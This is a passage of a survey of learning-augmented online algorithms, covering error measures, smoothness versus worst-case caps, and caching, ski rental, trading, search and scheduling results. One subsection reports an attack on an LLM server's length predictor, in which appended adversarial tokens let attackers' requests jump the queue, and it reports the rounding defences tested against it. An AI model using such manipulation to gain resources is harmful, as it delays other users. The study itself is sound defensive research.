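The term "ε-accurate" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In their 2018 caching paper, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii call a predictor ε-accurate if its total error is at most ε · OPT, so a small ε is good and zero is perfect. In the 2022 paper by Gupta and colleagues, a large ε is good and 1 is perfect, so a 0.01-accurate predictor can be wrong up to 99 percent of the time.

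### Near misses and gross errors

The main defence of error measures is that they distinguish near misses from gross errors, a point Gupta and colleagues make themselves. A model with a small constant bias is never exactly right, so its ε is 0, but its total error can be small. A model that is almost always right can still have an enormous total error because of a few extreme mistakes. Gupta and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and incomparable.

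Van den Brand and colleagues give the example of a road network in which the same roads become congested every rush hour, but in a slightly different order each day. A forecast of that order may get nearly every position wrong, but only by a few places. For their reachability algorithm, this forecast is nearly as good as a perfect one, although someone who only counted wrong predictions would reject it.

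That algorithm receives a predicted order in which connections will be added to a network. Suppose that t connections have arrived, and that they include the first p on the predicted list but not the next one. The algorithm has prepared for those p, but it must handle the other t − p separately at each query. The connection predicted to arrive in position p + 1 will actually arrive in position t + 1 or later, so its prediction is off by at least t − p. The number of connections handled separately is therefore never larger than the largest single error. If every prediction is off by at most three places, the algorithm never has to handle more than three connections separately, even in a network with a million connections.

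An error measure can also combine counting wrong predictions with measuring how far off they are. *Energy-Efficient Scheduling with Predictions* (2024) first counts a job as correctly predicted only if every detail is exact, then allows small deviations.

Azar, Panigrahi and Touitou (2023), in *Discrete-Smoothness in Online Algorithms with Predictions*, count errors in the solution. The predictor proposes a set S of items to buy, and one compares it with the optimal set. Let s be the number of proposed items that the optimal set doesn't contain, and let f(n) be the order of the best ratio without predictions on an instance of size n. An algorithm is discrete-smooth if

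ALG ≤ O(f(s)) · OPT_in + O(f(n)) · OPT_out,

where OPT_in is the part of the optimal cost that comes from items in S, and OPT_out is the rest. If the prediction is exactly right, the cost is within a constant factor of the optimum. If it is useless, the bound is still O(f(n)) · OPT, so this kind of smoothness includes a cap.

Their result for facility location has f(n) = log n. In this problem, a company opens warehouses as customers arrive one by one, and it pays for each warehouse and for the distance from each customer to a warehouse. Suppose there are a million customers, the predictor proposes 20 sites, and the optimal solution uses 12 of them and one other site, so s is 8. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, the algorithm's cost is up to 3 times the optimal cost for the 12 predicted warehouses and their customers, and up to 20 times for the remaining warehouse and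 its customers.

This count ignores the distance between predicted and actual sites, but the inequality still accounts for near misses because Azar and colleagues prove it for every feasible solution, not only the optimal one. When a predicted site is across the street from the optimal one, we can compare the algorithm with a solution that uses the predicted site instead. That solution costs only slightly more than the optimum and lies entirely within the prediction.

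### When the error itself jumps

Even with a sensible measure, a small change in the input can cause a huge error. Smoothness doesn't prevent this, as Coester and colleagues' caching example with pages 1 and 2 showed. Because Wei's capped algorithm compares total misses since the start, it can keep ignoring the predictor long after its predictions become correct again.

Predicting the best actions can be just as fragile, because one change in the input can replace the entire solution. In a version of another of their examples, parking costs 1 a day and a ten-day pass costs 9.5. A driver who needs all ten days should buy the pass, but if one day drops out, the driver should buy nine single tickets instead.

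Coester and colleagues call a type of prediction stable if small changes in the instance cause only small prediction errors. They propose predicting the solution of the dual problem, which in this example assigns a price to each day. The total of the prices should be as large as possible, but the days covered by any ticket or pass can't add up to more than it costs. For ten days, a price of 0.95 each is optimal, and for nine days, 1 each. The two sets of prices differ by only 1.4 in total. They prove that when the available purchases form a hierarchy, as they do here, some pair of optimal price lists differs by at most twice the cost of a single ticket for each day that changes.

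An algorithm can also use these prices. For any constant δ > 0, its expected cost is (1 + δ)OPT plus a term of order Rη/δ, where R is the ratio of a prediction-free algorithm for the same problem.

For metrical task systems, the dual solution is the estimate of future cost behind the earlier bound of OPT + η. Suppose the estimates are perfect for yesterday's cost functions ĉ_t, while today's are c_t. Coester and colleagues prove that η is at most the sum of span(ĉ_t − c_t) over all steps, where the span is the largest difference across the states minus the smallest. Together the two results give

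ALG ≤ OPT + Σ span(ĉ_t − c_t).

This bound compares two days' costs directly and no longer contains a prediction error. If there are 1,000 requests and each span is at most 0.01, a controller that uses yesterday's estimates has a total cost at most 10 above the optimum.

The sum is infinite for caching, because a request has infinite cost in every state where the page is missing, but the error stays finite. The estimates for two cache contents never differ by more than the number of page loads needed to turn one into the other, which is at most k, so replacing one request adds at most 2k to η. In the example with pages 1 and 2, the controller would therefore have at most 2k more misses than the optimum, however long the sequence runs. However, the predictor must supply a value for every possible cache content, whereas Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's algorithm needs only one number per request.

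## Whether one algorithm can have both guarantees

The hedging skier has both guarantees, because their ratio rises gradually with the error and never passes 3. For other problems, researchers usually start with an algorithm that has one guarantee and try to add the other. Adding a cap is easy when the algorithm can change course with little loss. Smoothness is often harder to add, and in one-way trading doing so always reduces consistency.

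### Adding a cap by switching

A system that runs for a long time can follow the predictor and fall back on a prediction-free algorithm when the predictor does badly. This works in caching because mistakes are easy to undo. Reloading a wrongly evicted page adds one miss, and replacing the entire cache takes at most k loads.

Wei's deterministic combination, which has at most twice as many misses as the better of its two components, is a special case of a 1991 result. A switching rule can keep its misses within a factor C₁ of one algorithm's and C₂ of another's, plus a constant, exactly when 1/C₁ + 1/C₂ ≤ 1. A designer who trusts the predictor could therefore choose a factor of 1.1 for the rule that follows the predictions and 11 for the baseline. Deterministic ski rental has the same limit, with factors of 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ.

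Switching at random avoids most of this loss, but the timing of the random choice matters. As in ski rental, a single coin toss at the start doesn't cap the expected ratio, because it leaves a fixed chance of following an uncapped rule forever.

Wei's randomized combination instead becomes less likely to follow either of its two simulated algorithms each time that algorithm misses, so it soon almost stops following a failing predictor. Its expected number of misses is at most 1 + δ times that of the better algorithm, plus a fixed number of order k/δ. For a cache of 1,000 pages and δ = 0.1, that fixed number is on the order of 10,000, which hardly matters to a server that handles billions of requests but could make up most of the misses in a short run. For a small δ, the guaranteed ratio stays below the 7.5 achievable without predictions until the prediction error is almost 1,400 times the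 optimum.

A skier can switch from renting to buying, but can't return the skis after buying them. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier can rent at first and still abandon the forecast later, as the hedging rule does by buying on day b/λ. If the forecast is for a long season, the rule has to delay the purchase because the skier can't undo it if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

For one-time decisions like this, a designer can find the choices that stay within the cap and rule out the rest. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* gives the range for ski rental: a skier stays within a cap of r exactly when they buy between day b/(r − 1) and day b(r − 1). For b = 100 and r = 3, the allowed days run from 50 to 200. Moving the obedient skier's choices to the nearest allowed day changes "day 1" to day 50 and "never" to day 200. This is the hedging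 rule with λ = 1/2.

### A paging algorithm with all three properties

In caching, which theorists also call paging, an algorithm can now have perfect consistency, a nearly optimal worst-case bound and performance that worsens slowly as prediction error grows. Chen and colleagues reached this result by examining how earlier algorithms decide when to follow the predictor. They describe each algorithm by how many evictions it lets the predictor guide. Predictive Marker allows about H_k of these for every clean page, and Rohatgi's algorithm allows one. Wei's deterministic combination allows more as long as the rule that always follows the predictor has fewer misses in total. Predictive Marker allows too many when the predictor is bad, and Rohatgi's algorithm allows too few when it is good.

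Chen and colleagues start from OnlineMin, a prediction-free algorithm with the best possible ratio, H_k. OnlineMin tracks every set of pages that an optimal policy could be holding, given the requests so far. If a requested page is in none of these sets, even the optimal policy must miss. The new algorithm follows the predictor on these misses, which is enough to make it optimal when the predictions are perfect.

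Each unavoidable miss also resets the budget to a small constant τ. On any other miss, the algorithm uses one unit of budget to follow the predictor if any is left, and otherwise evicts a page according to OnlineMin's priorities. It gains another unit when it has gone so long without a miss that OnlineMin would have incurred at least one in expectation. The algorithm can therefore keep following the predictor while its predictions are good, but bad predictions soon exhaust the budget.

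The proof gives a cap of H_k + τ + 1. For 1,000 pages and τ = 1, the cap is about 9.5, compared with 30 for Predictive Marker and 7.5 for the best algorithm without predictions. The error curve is of order 1 + log(η/OPT), which matches the best known for a capped algorithm. The algorithm has to be randomized, because Wei proves that a deterministic algorithm's ratio must grow at least in proportion to η/(k · OPT) until the ratio is of order k.

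Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on memory traces from SPEC CPU 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, with caches of 16 lines. They used two simple predictors: PLECO, which estimates the probability that a program will request a page, and POPU, which assumes that the program will keep requesting each page as often as it has so far. The table shows the average ratio of each algorithm's misses to the optimal number.

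| Algorithm | With PLECO | With POPU |
|---|---|---|
| Evict the least recently used page (no predictions) | 1.478 | 1.478 |
| Marker (no predictions) | 1.392 | 1.392 |
| Obedient rule | 1.404 | 1.261 |
| Predictive Marker | 1.335 | 1.312 |
| Rohatgi's algorithm | 1.335 | 1.320 |
| Wei's deterministic combination | 1.286 | 1.230 |
| Chen and colleagues' algorithm, τ = 1 | 1.249 | 1.220 |

Wei's combination of the obedient rule and the least-recently-used rule did better than either rule alone, presumably because neither is better on every program. With POPU, the obedient rule beat Predictive Marker and Rohatgi's algorithm, so a cap can worsen performance on ordinary inputs if the algorithm abandons the predictor too readily. The algorithms differ much less in performance than their caps would suggest.

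### Aiming past the prediction

Adding smoothness to a capped algorithm requires other methods. The line searcher may turn back just before reaching the target, so Benomar and Perchet have it aim a random distance beyond the prediction. The searcher replaces the predicted distance y with (1 + ρξ)y, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 set in advance. The random number ξ is never negative, averages 1 and exceeds any t ≥ 0 with probability 1/(1 + t)².

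If the target is at distance x and each trip is b times as long as the last, the expected ratio is at most

(b + 1 + 2ρ)/(b − 1) + 2(1 + ρ)/(b − 1) · η/x

when the prediction is too far or exact, and at most

(b + 1 + 2ρ)/(b − 1) + 4(b + 1)/ρ · η/x

when it is too near. With b = 3 and ρ = 1/2, the consistency worsens from 2 to 2.5. In return, if the target lies slightly beyond the prediction, so that the error is 1 percent of the true distance, the expected ratio falls from about 9.9 to at most 2.8. A larger ρ makes the curve for short predictions less steep but worsens the consistency further.

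The cap of 10 still holds on every run, because it holds for every prediction, including the randomly altered one, but the error curve holds only on average. In the same example, about 4 percent of the time the random addition is too small to reach the target, and the searcher then travels nearly ten times the necessary distance. Someone who searches thousands of times a day can rely on the average, but any single search still has that 4 percent risk.

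### Choosing an error curve in advance

In one-way trading, no method can add smoothness without giving up some consistency, because every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle. Elenter and colleagues let the trader decide where to give it up. The trader specifies a performance profile, which divides the possible peak rates into intervals and sets the highest acceptable ratio for each. This limit must be lowest around the forecast and can't fall as the peak moves away from it. The profile can be asymmetric, so a trader who fears a disappointing market more than a surprisingly good one can set stricter limits below the forecast.

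Some profiles cannot be achieved. The feasibility test goes through the intervals from the lowest rate upwards and calculates the least that the trader must convert to stay within each limit. A profile is feasible exactly when the total is no more than the whole dollar. The test takes time proportional to the number of intervals, and for a feasible profile it also produces the trading rule.

In one of their simulations, rates run from 1 to 100, the forecast is 67.8, and the cap is 4. The trader wants the lowest possible ratio t for peaks within 10 percent of the forecast, from about 61 to 74.6. The test then works as follows:

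1. Below 61, the trader's euros plus remaining dollars must be worth at least a quarter of the current rate. This requires converting 75 percent of the dollar by the time the rate reaches 61.
2. At 61, the limit tightens from 4 to t, so the trader must immediately convert enough to raise that value from 61/4 to 61/t.
3. From 61 to 74.6, the trader must keep converting so that the value stays at the current rate divided by t.
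4. Above 74.6, the limit returns to 4. For the values of t considered here, the trader already has enough euros to satisfy it.

With t = 2, these steps would require 110 percent of the dollar, so the profile is infeasible. The lowest feasible t is about 2.42. A trader who relied on the exact forecast could reach a ratio of 2.12 when it was right, but would have a ratio of 4 if the peak came just below the forecast. Accepting 2.42 instead of 2.12 therefore protects the trader against errors of up to 10 percent, with the same cap.

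Elenter and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 worst-case sequences with random forecasts and peaks within 10 percent of those forecasts. The profile-based rule did 20 to 50 percent better when the peak was below the forecast, 10 to 20 percent worse when it was above, and 22 percent better on average. Its advantage on real Bitcoin rates was smaller and less regular.

A profile with few intervals moves the jump without removing it. In the example, the ratio still jumps from 2.42 to 4 when the peak drops just below 61. More intervals make the steps smaller, but each one adds a requirement that uses up some of the dollar. The trader also needs a reasonable idea of how large the errors will be.

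Elenter and colleagues also designed a rule that remains Pareto-optimal and takes advantage of rates that don't climb continuously. It did better than the standard rule on daily Bitcoin rates once the rates rose above the forecast, but it was more brittle, which the researchers describe as unavoidable.

### One-max search, where smoothness needn't cost consistency

In one-max search, a seller with one item sees prices one at a time and must accept one without going back to an earlier price. A seller who waits too long may have to take the lowest possible price. Suppose prices range from 1 to 100. Without predictions, the best deterministic rule accepts the first price of at least 10, which gives a worst-case ratio of 10. With a forecast of the highest price, the consistency multiplied by the cap on the worst-case ratio must be at least 100, so a cap of 25 allows a consistency of 4.

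Benomar and colleagues found every rule that achieves this pair. Each rule sets a threshold based on the forecast and accepts the first price that reaches it. A threshold below 4 would break the cap, because the seller might accept less than 4 just before the price rose to 100. A threshold above 25 would also break it, because the price might peak just below the threshold and then fall to 1. For consistency, when the forecast is at least 4, the threshold must be between a quarter of the forecast and the forecast itself. Any threshold that meets these conditions gives a Pareto-optimal rule, so there are many to choose from, including smooth ones.

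Sun and colleagues' older rule, from 2021, uses a threshold of 4 for forecasts below 4 and then follows the line 3.125 + 0.21875y, where y is the forecast. When the forecast reaches 25, the threshold jumps from about 8.6 to 25. If the forecast is 25 and the price peaks at 24.9, the seller refuses 24.9 and may end up selling at 1. The smooth rule stays on the line, which reaches 25 when the forecast is 100. The table compares the two rules when prices climb gradually to the peak and then fall to 1.

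| Forecast, actual peak | Older rule: threshold | Older rule: ratio | Smooth rule: threshold | Smooth rule: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25 | 25 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 25, 24.9 | 25 | 24.9 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 30, 30 | 25 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| 30, 24 | 25 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| 100, 100 | 25 | 4.0 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 100, 24 | 25 | 24.0 | 25 | 24.0 |

Let E be the factor by which the forecast missed, which is the larger of y/p\* and p\*/y, where p\* is the actual peak. Benomar and colleagues prove that the smooth rule's ratio is at most

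min{25, 4 · E^1.32}.

This ratio is about 4.5 at a 10 percent error. It passes the prediction-free ratio of 10 when the forecast is off by a factor of 2, and reaches the cap when the forecast is off by a factor of 4.

The last row of the table also shows why no other deterministic rule with the same consistency and cap can have a smaller exponent. If the forecast is 100, consistency requires a threshold of at least 25 and the cap requires one of at most 25, so the threshold must be exactly 25. A peak just below 25 then gives a ratio of almost 25, with E close to 4. A bound of the form 4 · E^u must therefore satisfy 4 · 4^u ≥ 25, so u is at least 1.32.

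For prices from 1 to 100, this argument proves the smooth rule optimal when the cap is at least about 21.5. For lower caps, the rule is still smooth and Pareto-optimal, but a better exponent may be possible. If one measures the error by |p\* − y|/p\* instead, the smooth rule has, for every cap, the best possible linear bound on the share of the peak price that the seller receives.

Smoothness can make the ratio worse when the forecast is right, but this doesn't show up in the consistency or the cap. When the forecast of 30 is exactly right, the older rule has a ratio of 1.2 and the smooth rule has a ratio of 3.1. Both are below the consistency of 4, which is set by the hardest forecast, 100.

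A seller can also choose a rule between these two. If the threshold rises more steeply above a forecast of 25 and reaches its maximum at 62.5 instead of 100, the exponent doubles to 2.64. The bound at a 10 percent error is then about 5.1, but the seller gets a better price when forecasts in the upper range are correct.

### Random thresholds and a margin for error

Benomar and Perchet had earlier smoothed the older rule by randomizing its threshold for forecasts of 25 or more. The threshold becomes 25 · e^(−ρU), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1/2, the consistency worsens from 4 to about 5.1. Their theorem also weakens the cap on the seller's ratio by the same factor, from 25 to 31.8, but this loss comes from the proof. The ratio never exceeds 25, because the random threshold stays between 15 and 25, which is within the safe range. The smooth deterministic rule keeps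 the consistency at 4 and the cap at 25.

Li and colleagues instead replace consistency with ε-consistency, the worst ratio over all forecasts that miss by at most a fixed margin ε. In one-max search, a small enough margin doesn't worsen the trade-off. With ε = 1, for example, a seller can have a ratio of at most 4 for every error up to 1 and still have a cap of 25.

For mid-range forecasts, their rule sets the threshold at y − ε. If the forecast is 11, the seller accepts 10, so an error of up to 1 gives a ratio of at most 1.2. But if the price peaks at 9.99, the seller may receive only 1, and the ratio jumps to almost 10. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish tolerance from smoothness. Tolerance suits someone who knows the largest error to expect, for example from a measuring instrument's stated accuracy, while an error curve also covers errors slightly larger than expected.

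### Tests on market data

Benomar and colleagues tested the smooth and older rules on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024, which ranged from $3,858 to $108,946. The seller had to sell within a ten-week window. The forecast was a weighted average of the window's actual maximum and the maximum of the previous ten weeks, and the researchers changed the weight to vary the error. In three quarters of the windows, they replaced the last price with the five-year minimum to imitate a crash.

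They recorded the worst ratio among 100 windows and averaged it over 50 repetitions. With a perfect forecast, both rules had a ratio of about 2.3. As the error grew, the older rule's ratio quickly rose to its cap of about 12, while the smooth rule's ratio rose more gradually. Synthetic sequences with prices from 1 to 5 showed the same pattern. These results support the theory, but the crashes were artificial and the experiments focused on the worst window, so the results don't predict an ordinary seller's profits.

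Li and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which a seller sold one unit of the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, each month from 2020 to 2024. The forecast was the previous month's highest price. They took the highest and lowest possible prices from the same five years, which a real seller couldn't have known. Their rule with a margin for error had a ratio of 1.15, meaning that it collected 87 percent of the best possible total. Their rule without a margin had a ratio of 1.17, and the competing rules, including the smooth rule, ranged from 1.18 to 1.21. With this simple forecast, the choice of rule changed the total by only a few percent.

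### When smoothness costs average performance

In ski rental, a skier can make the error curve less steep without changing the consistency or the cap, but the average cost may rise. Benomar and Perchet study a family of rules that differ only in how long the skier waits to buy after a forecast of a short season. With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, the purchase moves from day 100 to day 200 as a parameter ρ increases from 0 to 1. Every rule has a consistency of 1.5 and a cap of 3. The slope of the error curve is 1 + λ/ρ, which is unbounded for a purchase on day 100, 2 for day 150, and 1.5 for day 200.

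Waiting makes the rule smoother but raises the cost of a long season, because the skier pays more rent before buying. Suppose the forecast is on the correct side of 100 days with probability 0.8. The bound on the expected ratio is then 1.6 + 0.2ρ, which is 1.6 for the skier who buys on day 100 and 1.8 for the one who waits until day 200. A skier who cares only about this average can lower the bound to 1.51 by also changing λ to 0.39.

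*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* proposes ways to choose among rules that satisfy the same cap. One approach compares each rule's ratio with that of an ideal algorithm, which knows the input but must respect the same cap. The designer can minimize either the largest or the average gap between the two ratios, and can give more weight to errors that seem more likely. Another approach minimizes the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes.

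A ski rental experiment in the same paper also shows that waiting longer to buy can raise the average ratio. Skis cost 10, the cap is 5, and the season can differ from the forecast by up to 90 percent. The average ratio is 1.68 for the rule that buys on day 10 after a short forecast and 2.22 for the smoothest rule in the family, which waits until day 40. Rules that minimize the average gap or the risk have ratios between 1.34 and 1.37, but they use the range of possible errors to choose the purchase day, while the family from Benomar and Perchet uses only the forecast.

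The one-max search results depend heavily on the designer's goal. Prices run from 1 to 1,000, and the peak again differs from the forecast by up to 90 percent. Every rule in the table has a cap of 100, except possibly the one built for a fixed error range. The average ratios are calculated as if all errors in this range were equally likely, and the average profits as if small errors were more common.

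| How the rule sets its threshold | Average ratio | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum gap from the ideal | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Smallest average gap from the ideal | 4.4 | 20.5 |
| Best average over the worst 90% of outcomes | 9.8 | 35.8 |
| Best average over the worst 10% of outcomes | 6.0 | 27.5 |
| Built for a fixed error range | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Sun and colleagues' rule | 4.6 | 13.9 |
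| Follows the forecast within the safe range | 15.7 | 28.0 |

The rule with the highest profit has an average ratio more than twice that of the rules with the best average ratios. A missed sale greatly worsens the ratio, but a few very good sales can make up for it in the average profit.

### Scheduling

For scheduling jobs of unknown length on one machine, researchers have only recently worked out the best trade-off between consistency and the cap. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, prove that the best consistency for a deterministic scheduler with a cap of R, for any R above 2, is

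c(R) = R · (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2))).

This formula covers the worst case over any number of jobs. A consistency of 1.1 allows a cap of about 3.6, whereas Kumar and colleagues' algorithm has a cap of 12. At a consistency of 1.01, the new cap is about 10.2. For 100 jobs, earlier results had shown only that the cap was between 3.8 and 100.

The scheduler follows the predicted order as closely as it can while ensuring that, if all unfinished jobs were about to end, its objective value would be at most R times the optimum. When running the next predicted job alone would break this condition, the scheduler also gives the waiting jobs some time. Every deterministic scheduler whose worst-case ratio is capped at R must meet the same condition, because an adversary could end all the jobs at any moment.

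The paper's main theorems give this scheduler consistency and caps but no error curve. The scheduler uses only the predicted order, so errors in the predicted lengths don't matter if the order is still right. Using only the order doesn't limit the damage when the order is slightly wrong.

In concurrent work, Li, Christianson and Li give an algorithm that comes close to the same trade-off using predicted job lengths, but it returns to round-robin at the first prediction error. Benomar and Perchet point out that an arbitrarily small error in one job's length makes it perform no better than round-robin. They expect it to behave like round-robin in any realistic use, since predicted lengths are never perfectly accurate.

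## How wrong predictions get, and whether a running system can tell

Smoothness is most useful when prediction errors are usually small, and worst-case robustness is most useful when some errors are huge. Operators have to measure the errors to learn which case to expect, because the theorems don't establish how large errors are in practice. How soon a running system can detect an error also matters, because it can avoid some harm by reacting in time.

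### What an algorithm can see while it runs

Suppose skis cost 100 and the forecast is 300 days. A skier with λ = 1/2 buys on day 50. Until then, the skier can't tell a correct forecast from a badly wrong one, because 49 days of skiing are consistent with both. The skier learns the error only when the season ends, long after buying. Zhao and colleagues therefore stress that λ can't depend on the actual error. A running system needs earlier signs of trouble, limits on what it may do, or a fallback it can reverse.

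A skier with a forecast of 99 days who is still skiing on day 100 knows the forecast was wrong and can still buy. In caching, signs of a wrong prediction can come even earlier. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* bases its algorithm, GUARD, on a property of optimal eviction. If an optimal policy evicts a page and that page later returns, every page that stayed in the cache must have been requested in the meantime. So if a page returns while another page in the cache has not been used since the eviction, some prediction was wrong. GUARD then evicts a random unused page and protects the returning page from eviction until the end of the phase.

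In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's example with pages a, b and c, page b soon returns while a sits unused. GUARD treats this as a sign of a wrong prediction and evicts a after a few misses instead of keeping it for the whole block. With perfect predictions the sign never appears, and GUARD stays optimal. Its competitive ratio is at most 2H_k + 2, about 17 for a cache of 1,000 pages, and the check adds only constant work per request. Comparing total misses with those of a classical algorithm detects errors later, because the classical algorithm may itself be far from optimal. However, GUARD's sign doesn't show how large the error was or whether the next predictions will be better.

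Adjusting trust gradually from past results is harder. Xia, Nixon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* that a miss may come long after the eviction that caused it, so a cache often changes its settings too late. On 106 storage traces, a cache that adjusted itself after individual misses did better than a single fixed setting for all traces, but much worse than the best fixed setting for each trace.

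Dallot and colleagues suggest using a separate monitor to estimate the predictor's accuracy and change the trust parameter when the accuracy changes. Their guarantees hold on every stretch of the sequence, so each new setting's guarantee applies from the moment of the change. The monitor's estimate will still lag behind a sudden failure of the predictor.

### The 2021 caching experiments

*Robust Learning-Augmented Caching* (Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues, 2021) reports the first broad test of capped caching algorithms with modern predictors. The test used memory traces from 13 programs in the SPEC CPU2006 benchmark, with the first 80 percent of each trace for training and the last 10 percent for testing. The predictor was Parrot, a neural network that imitates Belady's rule using the last 30 requests and the 16 items in the cache. It outputs which item to evict and an estimate of when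 an item will be requested again.

Even with all the training data, following the estimated return times produced fewer hits than the prediction-free Marker algorithm on 5 of the 13 programs. On one of them, the hit rate was 11.9 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for Marker. Following the item named by the same network was worse than Marker on only one program. On the largest trace, this method had a hit rate of 43.9 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for Marker and an optimum of 44.6 percent.

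When predictions were good, the performance lost to a worst-case cap depended on how the algorithm enforced it. The loss was smallest, and only slight, for algorithms that followed either the predictor or Marker and switched when the other was clearly ahead, as Wei's deterministic combination does. These algorithms followed good predictors more than 97 percent of the time. Randomized switching followed them about 90 percent of the time, and the remaining algorithms, including Predictive Marker, at most 85 percent. Those remaining algorithms did only slightly better than Marker even when the predictor was excellent. Randomized switching has the better theoretical guarantee, but in these tests it took too long to settle on the better option.

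To test the effect of bad predictions, Chłędowski and colleagues retrained Parrot on 1 percent of the training data. It then clearly beat Marker on only four programs. On two others, it had more than twice as many misses above the optimum as the standard rule of evicting the least recently used item. Chłędowski and colleagues call the cap "a cheap worst-case insurance", and most of the capped algorithms stayed close to Marker even there, though the randomized switchers did noticeably worse.

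The retrained predictor was poor from the start, so it is fairly easy to detect. A predictor that fails after a long good period would be harder to detect with a rule that compares total misses.

### What later benchmarks changed

Later tests suggest that a cap can improve ordinary performance too. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching* used the same 13 programs with simpler predictors. With PLECO, adding GUARD to the rule that always follows predictions lowered its ratio from 1.404 to 1.226. With a predictor that labels which pages an optimal policy would evict, the ratio fell from 1.281 to 1.171. These predictors make enough mistakes on ordinary inputs for the protection to help more than it hurts.

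Xia and colleagues used a much larger set of 5,175 traces from production systems and kept 1,035 of them for testing. They compared each algorithm with FIFO, which evicts whatever has been in the cache longest. On their worst traces, the learned policy LRB and the hand-written rule LIRS had 20 to 72 percent more misses than FIFO. The best earlier learned policy, 3L-Cache, had up to 8.8 percent more.

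These failures are far milder than the 50-fold loss in Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's example, and a rule that uses no learning was among the worst. But the percentages are relative to FIFO, not the optimum, so they aren't competitive ratios. Xia and colleagues also left out traces with fewer than 100,000 objects, on which they say LRB and 3L-Cache do extremely poorly.

The caching system S4-FIFO watches the first 20 percent of a trace and then picks one of 18 settings for a simple set of queues. It doesn't predict anything about individual pages. Every available setting is reasonable, so a bad prediction can do only limited damage. The training objective also uses FIFO as a reference point, so the model learns to avoid settings that do worse than FIFO. On its worst trace, S4-FIFO had 0.8 percent more misses than FIFO. Its average improvement over FIFO was 8 percent greater than 3L-Cache's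 with large caches, but slightly smaller with small caches.

Xia and colleagues measured reliability but did not prove a worst-case bound. They set the competitive ratio aside because arbitrary request sequences rarely occur in practice. Their training and test traces came from the same 14 sources, so the test was easier than one on an unfamiliar workload. In a separate test, however, a model trained on traces from a content delivery network also worked on Twitter's caches.

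### Predicting how long a language model will write

A server that runs a language model for many users can shorten the average wait by handling short answers first. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so many recent schedulers predict it. If a long answer is predicted to be short, other requests wait behind it. The server may also run out of memory, because each answer takes up more memory as it grows.

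No predictor that sees only the prompt can always predict the answer's length exactly, because the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. *Beyond Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sending the same prompts to two models 20 times each. For conversation prompts, the standard deviation of the answer's length was between 10 and 47 percent of its mean. The test used three prompts from each dataset, so the range is only a rough guide.

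Larger errors also occur. *OUTLETS* (2026) found that the answer lengths of one model varied by orders of magnitude. In *MAPS* (2026), the uncorrected predictor underestimated a noticeable share of requests, some severely. A scheduler therefore has to handle constant moderate errors and occasional severe ones.

Even with perfect predictions, always running the shortest remaining job minimizes the average wait but can leave long requests waiting for a very long time. A consistency guarantee for the average doesn't protect the users who sent those requests. *Beyond Prediction* describes a scheduler that doesn't predict lengths and gives recent arrivals only limited priority over older requests. Its 99th-percentile completion time was up to 35 to 50 percent lower than that of a shortest-first scheduler that knew every length.

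One advantage of length predictions is that a running system can detect when they are too low. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) studies a server that is given only a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on each answer's length. Planning for u never exceeds the memory, but it reserves too much. With R = u/ℓ, the competitive ratio of this cautious plan is between R(1 + √R)/2 and R(1 + R)/2, or between 6 and 10 when R = 4. The paper's better scheduler starts with ℓ as its estimate, raises the estimate as an answer grows, and can cancel and restart requests when memory runs short. Its competitive ratio grows only with the logarithm of R. Both results assume that the true length lies within the bounds.

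### Errors that users cause on purpose

Users who write the predictor's input can deliberately cause prediction errors. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) attacked TRAIL, a scheduler that estimates an answer's length from the language model's internal activations. They searched for 20 tokens that would lower the estimate when added to the end of a request. The predicted length fell by up to 83.4 percent, but the model's answers still averaged several hundred tokens.

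They then ran five workloads, each with 5 attacked requests and 20 ordinary ones. The attacked requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average, partly because their answers were somewhat shorter. The average wait for other users changed little, but when the server could process only 16 requests at once, the worst-affected 5 percent of ordinary requests took at least 1.35 to 1.43 times as long, averaged over the workloads.

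The attack is limited in practice because it requires full access to the model and the length predictor, and a new search for every request. It also makes the answers worse. For Llama-3-8B, the share that a judge preferred to a reference answer fell from 84 to 23 percent. Still, an attacker may not need access to the exact target, since token sequences built for Llama-3-8B lowered the lengths predicted for another model, Mistral-7B, by 59 percent on average.

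Rounding every prediction up to a multiple of 128 tokens reduced the attackers' speedup from 1.42 to 1.25 and the worst slowdowns of other requests from 1.43 to 1.13. Treating every answer as at least 120 tokens long cut the speedup to 1.20 but raised the share of ordinary requests that were delayed from 37 to 59 percent.

The experiment was small and used a single graphics processor, so its numbers may not carry over to a large service. But it shows why average error on past traffic is a poor guide once users have a reason to mislead the predictor. The error curve and the cap both still hold during an attack. The attacker chooses where on the curve the system operates, but can't change the cap.

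Errors can also occur together without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical database whose size estimates become wrong after its tables change. The database then chooses slow ways to answer queries, and a downstream scheduler detects the delay but not its cause.

### Predictions that state their own uncertainty

A predictor can also output a measure of its uncertainty. *MAPS* uses calibrated upper limits on answer length, which made underestimates much rarer, and *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) fits a distribution of output lengths to each request. *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the simpler case of an interval with a coverage probability, such as "between 100 and 300 days, with probability at least 90 percent". Conformal prediction can produce such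 intervals from any predictor if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

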